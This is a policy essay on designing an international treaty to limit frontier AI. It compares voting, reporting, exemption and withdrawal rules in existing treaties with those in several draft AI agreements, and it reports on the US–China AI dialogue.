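From here on, descriptions of existing treaties' provisions and history are unconfirmed unless a source is named. A drafter should check them against the official texts.

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. During a health emergency, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends measures to governments and often advises against closing borders. Article 43 allows a country to be stricter than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would work as well. A country whose measure significantly interferes with international traffic, for instance by delaying travellers for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its public health reasons and the evidence. It must report the measure within 48 hours of introducing it. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but can't cancel the measure.

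Governments have often ignored this duty. Dozens went beyond WHO's advice during the Ebola epidemic of 2014, and few explained why. In February 2020 a group of lawyers wrote in The Lancet that at least two-thirds of the countries restricting travel because of the new coronavirus hadn't reported their measures to WHO. Governments faced no penalty for failing to explain their measures, and those that did explain could expect to be asked to reconsider.

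The governments may have been right to close their borders. New Zealand closed its borders early and had very few deaths in the first year. Article 43 sensibly lets countries be stricter than the experts advise, but it gives them hardly any reason to report what they are doing.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country must give its reasons by describing those events in a notice to all the other parties and the UN Security Council. The notice period is understood to be three months, although *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives six.

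Only North Korea has used the article. According to Finke, it gave notice in 1993 and changed its mind before the notice period ended, then withdrew in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution of the UN's nuclear inspectors. It seems to have argued that the 1993 notice had only one day left to run, which gave the other parties a day to respond instead of three months. Many of them still don't recognise the withdrawal.

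North Korea gave reasons, so it met that part of the duty. But the treaty lets the departing country decide whether its reasons are good enough, and nobody else had clear authority to reject them. The other governments had more than three years to act on the explanation before North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, but they didn't prevent the test.

The European Central Bank (ECB) is a closer model for a treaty's technical body because 21 countries share it. Article 284 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the ECB to send a yearly report on its activities and monetary policy to the European Parliament and the other main EU institutions. The ECB's president presents the report to the Parliament, which can debate it. The president also answers questions from a parliamentary committee about four times a year.

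The ECB has done this reliably, but the duty applies on a regular schedule, whether or not the bank misses its target. When euro-area inflation passed 10% in late 2022, the ECB didn't have to send a special letter. The Parliament also can't change the inflation target or dismiss the president. National legislatures have even less formal influence, although then-president Mario Draghi went to the German parliament in 2012 to defend a plan to buy government bonds. The head of an AI body could do the same in a country heavily affected by the body's rules.

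A permanent institution with its own staff and a fixed deadline seems to explain itself more reliably than a government that may lose something by doing so. Experience with the Paris Agreement on climate change also suggests this. Finke reports that its parties were due to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

An AI treaty should therefore set consequences for governments that fail to explain themselves. The notice period for a country's withdrawal could begin only once the country had published its reasons, and a government that owed a letter of explanation could lose its vote until it sent one.

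### Blocking votes and approving votes

When governments disagree with a treaty's technical body, or with one another about a suspected violation, the outcome may depend on which side has to win enough votes. Two arms control treaties handle inspection requests in opposite ways.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or at least 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. If 11 members decline to vote against it, the inspection proceeds.

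Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, at least 30 of the 51 council members would have to approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request. Twenty-two members could therefore block an inspection by withholding their votes.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Result if nobody votes | Inspection | No inspection |
| Fewest members who can make sure of an inspection | 11 | 30 |
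| Fewest members who can prevent one | 31 | 22 |

The difference matters most when governments prefer not to take sides. Suppose a third of each council supports the country requesting the inspection, a third supports the suspected country, and the rest abstain. In the chemical weapons council, about 14 members would object, far fewer than the 31 needed to block the inspection, so it would go ahead. In the nuclear test council, only 17 members would approve, too few to authorize an inspection.

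The chemical weapons rule also appears to bar both the requesting country and the suspected country from voting. If both have seats on the council, 39 members can vote, but stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes, so nine supporters are enough for it to go ahead.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred violations, or governments may have feared that inspectors would find nothing and the accused country would then demand an inspection in return. The unused procedure is as hard to interpret as Britain's unused override of the Bank of England. The nuclear test rule can't operate yet because the treaty isn't in force. Several of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

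### Binding changes by majority

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a majority of governments bind the rest. Scientific and technical panels advise the parties, who can then speed up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change, called an adjustment, by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. About six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment to the treaty, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

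As far as is known, the parties have agreed every adjustment by consensus. Reluctant governments may have settled because they could have lost a vote. But cheap substitutes also became available for many of the chemicals, so governments had less to fight about.

An AI treaty could use a similar double majority. Without it, countries with no AI industry could vote for very strict limits and lose little themselves. Suppose 60 countries join and six of them have large data centres for AI. An adjustment would need 40 votes, including at least four of the six and 28 of the other 54. Even together, the United States and China would need a third country from the six to block a change, so they would probably refuse to sign a treaty on those terms.

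The Protocol's original 1987 rule counted shares of consumption. If an AI treaty counted shares of computing power, the United States might be able to block a change alone, since it probably has more than half of the world's total. That would make the rule easier for the United States to accept than for China.

### Tightening, loosening and leaving

The parties can overrule the technical body together, or one country can depart from its rules or leave the treaty altogether. Since a mistaken halt is usually easier to undo than a mistaken permission, the treaty should treat stricter and looser rules differently in each case:

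| | To tighten a limit | To loosen a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Collective override | The technical body acts at once, and the limit stays unless a majority objects within 30 days | Three-quarters must approve, after reading the technical body's estimate |
| National opt-out | Any country may be stricter if it publishes its reasons within 48 hours | Not allowed without a collective vote |
| Withdrawal | Rarely needed, so short notice is enough | Long notice, published reasons and inspections until the end |

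Under the three-quarters rule, a small group of overly cautious governments, just six on a 20-member council, could keep a useful model from the whole world. A simple majority should therefore be enough when the technical body supports the looser limit. The three-quarters requirement would apply only when governments wanted to take more risk than their experts advised.

Stricter national rules can also do harm. A government might ban foreign models in the name of safety when its real aim is to protect its own companies. The treaty could require the government to apply the same rule to domestic models, and other parties could ask for the evidence, as WHO can under Article 43.

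A national opt-out that loosens a limit is much more dangerous because the other countries bear part of the risk. A country that wants such an opt-out has to persuade the others, break the rules or leave.

Leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't reliably keep countries in. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a party leave a treaty without such a clause if all the parties consent, if they meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party can sometimes also withdraw because of a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a country outside the treaty getting a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have.

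The treaty could also forbid withdrawal when it would be most tempting. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a country at war stays bound until the conflict ends, even if its 12 months' notice has expired. No nuclear power has joined that treaty, so nobody knows whether one would obey the rule. A government that thought it was losing a war would be the least likely to comply with a treaty limit on its AI.

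### When a major power wants an exemption

Norland, a fictional major power, belongs to a treaty that tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The technical body puts the current risk at 0.7 in 10,000. After several attacks on its electricity grid, Norland asks to train a model above the treaty's limit so that it can find the grid's flaws before the attackers do. The technical body estimates that the training would add 0.6 in 10,000, bringing the total to 1.3 in 10,000.

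The 20-member council needs 15 votes to grant the exemption, and Norland can't vote on its own request. Norland publishes its reasons and the losses it expects from further attacks, and the technical body publishes its estimate. Twelve members vote in favour and seven against, so the request fails. Norland's president then hints that the country may leave.

If Norland left, its developers would add 4 in 10,000 to the risk. Let *p* be the probability that a refusal makes Norland leave. The expected risk, in 10,000, is 0.7 + 4*p* after a refusal and 1.3 after an exemption. The two are equal when *p* is 15%. If the other governments think *p* is higher than that, granting the exemption looks safer, even though it breaks the tolerance.

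That calculation leaves out the other major powers. If an exemption for Norland led three of them to demand the same, the total would reach 3.1 (0.7 plus four times 0.6). The council should then grant the exemption only if it thinks Norland is more than 60% likely to leave without it. This assumes that the three wouldn't have asked otherwise and that an exemption would certainly keep Norland in the treaty. Neither is guaranteed, but the example shows why a council that looks at each request separately will grant too many.

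A smaller exemption might satisfy both sides. Norland could train the model on isolated computers for 90 days, with inspectors from two rival countries present, and then hand the weights to the technical body for safekeeping. If that reduced the added risk to 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and Norland would need an exemption only from the training limit, not from the tolerance. Three of the seven opponents would have to change their votes.

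That would leave only 0.1 in 10,000 below the tolerance, so a second exemption of the same size wouldn't fit. The treaty should require the council to add up all current exemptions before it grants another. A country that applied later would have to wait or reduce the risk from its other projects.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, in 2005. The United States asked for exemptions for farmers who had no practical substitute, and the parties allowed it to use more than a third of its 1991 amount that year. It had to reapply for later years, and a technical committee examined each request. The amounts fell to almost nothing over roughly the next decade, and the United States stayed in the treaty. This precedent is politically encouraging, but similar exemptions for AI would be riskier. Another season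 of methyl bromide did limited and fairly predictable damage, whereas a dangerous AI model could cause a catastrophe in the first week of its exemption.

### What the draft AI treaties provide

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning the training of any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

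A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to the council's own decisions, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's head can change a training limit immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either country can end an emergency limit by refusing to approve it.

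These vetoes are good at preventing looser rules, because neither country can raise the limit without the other, but much worse at keeping emergency limits in force. The chemical weapons rule suggests keeping an emergency limit for 90 days unless both countries vote to end it. One superpower could then hold the other to a mistaken limit, but the limit would be temporary, and the two countries would have chosen the head of the technical body together.

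The draft also doesn't restrict the 30-day emergency power to lowering the limit. A government could argue that failing to allow a defensive model "poses a security risk" and press the technical body's head to raise the limit. A drafter should add that restriction.

Challenge inspections need the agreement of both council members, and the inspection article does not stop a suspect from voting. China and the United States could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory. The council also needs consensus to punish a violation. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and letting each run its own checks. Inspectors from both countries must also give written approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. These checks should catch problems at declared sites, but the main reason to want a challenge inspection is to look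 for a secret data centre.

The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the draft. Under Article III of that version, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. A majority, which is eight if all 15 vote, can approve an inspection or keep an emergency limit in place after 30 days. A council member suspected of a violation has only one vote. The closest thing to a common parliament in these drafts is the meeting of all the parties, held at least once a year, which elects the other ten council members and considers possible violations.

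The 15-member version handles a violation by a superpower better in theory, but the two-member version has a better chance of attracting the superpowers, without which the treaty would achieve little. Under the two-member version, other countries have hardly any say. The United States and China can agree to amend the treaty without a vote by anyone else, but they have to send the other parties an explanation of the amendment's reasons and expected effects. Scher and colleagues argue that fewer decision-makers make the system more responsive and that the arrangement reflects who has the power.

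Their draft does include some duties to explain. A party that suspects another can ask for clarification, and the suspected party must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A party that takes "Protective Actions" against a dangerous AI project must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. These actions can include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes, and the council reviews them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft's verification, dispute and withdrawal procedures as alternatives to military conflict. But the attacking country may judge for itself whether its evidence is credible, and it may delay publishing its statement until security permits. Bombing on poor evidence could start the war the agreement is meant to prevent, so an independent finding should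 come first except when an attack is imminent.

The draft requires reasons for attacking a data centre but not for leaving the treaty. A departing country must decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests and give 12 months' notice, but it doesn't have to describe the events. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV* has the same notice period. Under the later draft, the country must also hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, meaning those above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A country that wants to leave to build more powerful AI is unlikely to surrender the hardware it needs. It would have a strong reason to leave without notice or to cheat while remaining a member.

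Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. He imagines an outsider that has just acquired enough chips to match the leading members, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. If the outsider could catch up that quickly, a member bound for 12 months might fall eight months behind, and would probably leave before the notice period ended. If no outsider could catch up, the longer period would disadvantage members much less, and Finke wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause at all. A treaty could set 12 months as the rule and shorten it to four if the technical body confirmed that an outsider was building a large enough data centre.

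Finke also proposes that the limits last five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax them. If the parties can't agree on the organisation's conditions, they can extend the agreement for two years or end it. That protects governments from being bound by experts whose view of the risk they don't share. But, as Finke acknowledges, a developer that expects the limits to end can spend the five years preparing to expand.

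*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) explicitly allows countries to adopt stricter rules than the treaty's. Under the draft, a future agency would adjust the limits, and the parties would discuss changes at a conference at least once a year. The articles on these subjects don't specify who prevails if the agency and the conference disagree. Countries would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the five members with a veto are among the countries most likely to be suspected or are allied with them.

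All of these drafts limit computing power instead of setting a numerical tolerance for catastrophe. This makes the trigger clearer, because a training run above the limit is easier to recognise than a risk above 1 in 10,000. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run at the limit would after two years achieve what had once taken nine times as much computing power, so the risk could rise a great deal without anybody exceeding the limit. Their draft would also restrict research to slow this, and would let the technical body test models to see whether the limits need to change. The technical body should also have to explain to all the parties every year why it thinks the existing limit is still low enough.

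### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China, the two countries on MIRI's proposed council, have started talking, but about much less than a treaty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House announced a dialogue in September 2026 that was to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a separate agreement to create a channel for warnings.

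US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced the most specific result so far, an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions". Nobody is known to have defined a major action or proposed a way to check compliance.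 The same article cites the Chinese state news agency's version, in which Xi called more generally for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China is not confirmed to have endorsed Bessent's wording.

The dialogue is not known to have produced a joint text, a limit on training or a technical body, and the American position makes a binding limit unlikely soon. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit, on the day he met Xi, that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two governments still disagree about AI chips and export controls. The presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

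Even governments that reject any common limit could turn the alert channel into a useful duty to explain. The other side learns from an alert that something has happened, but not necessarily why or whether it could happen again. The two governments could agree to follow each alert with a written account within five days, as MIRI's draft requires for suspected violations. They would also have to define a serious incident in advance, or each could decide afterwards that its own incident hadn't been serious enough to report.
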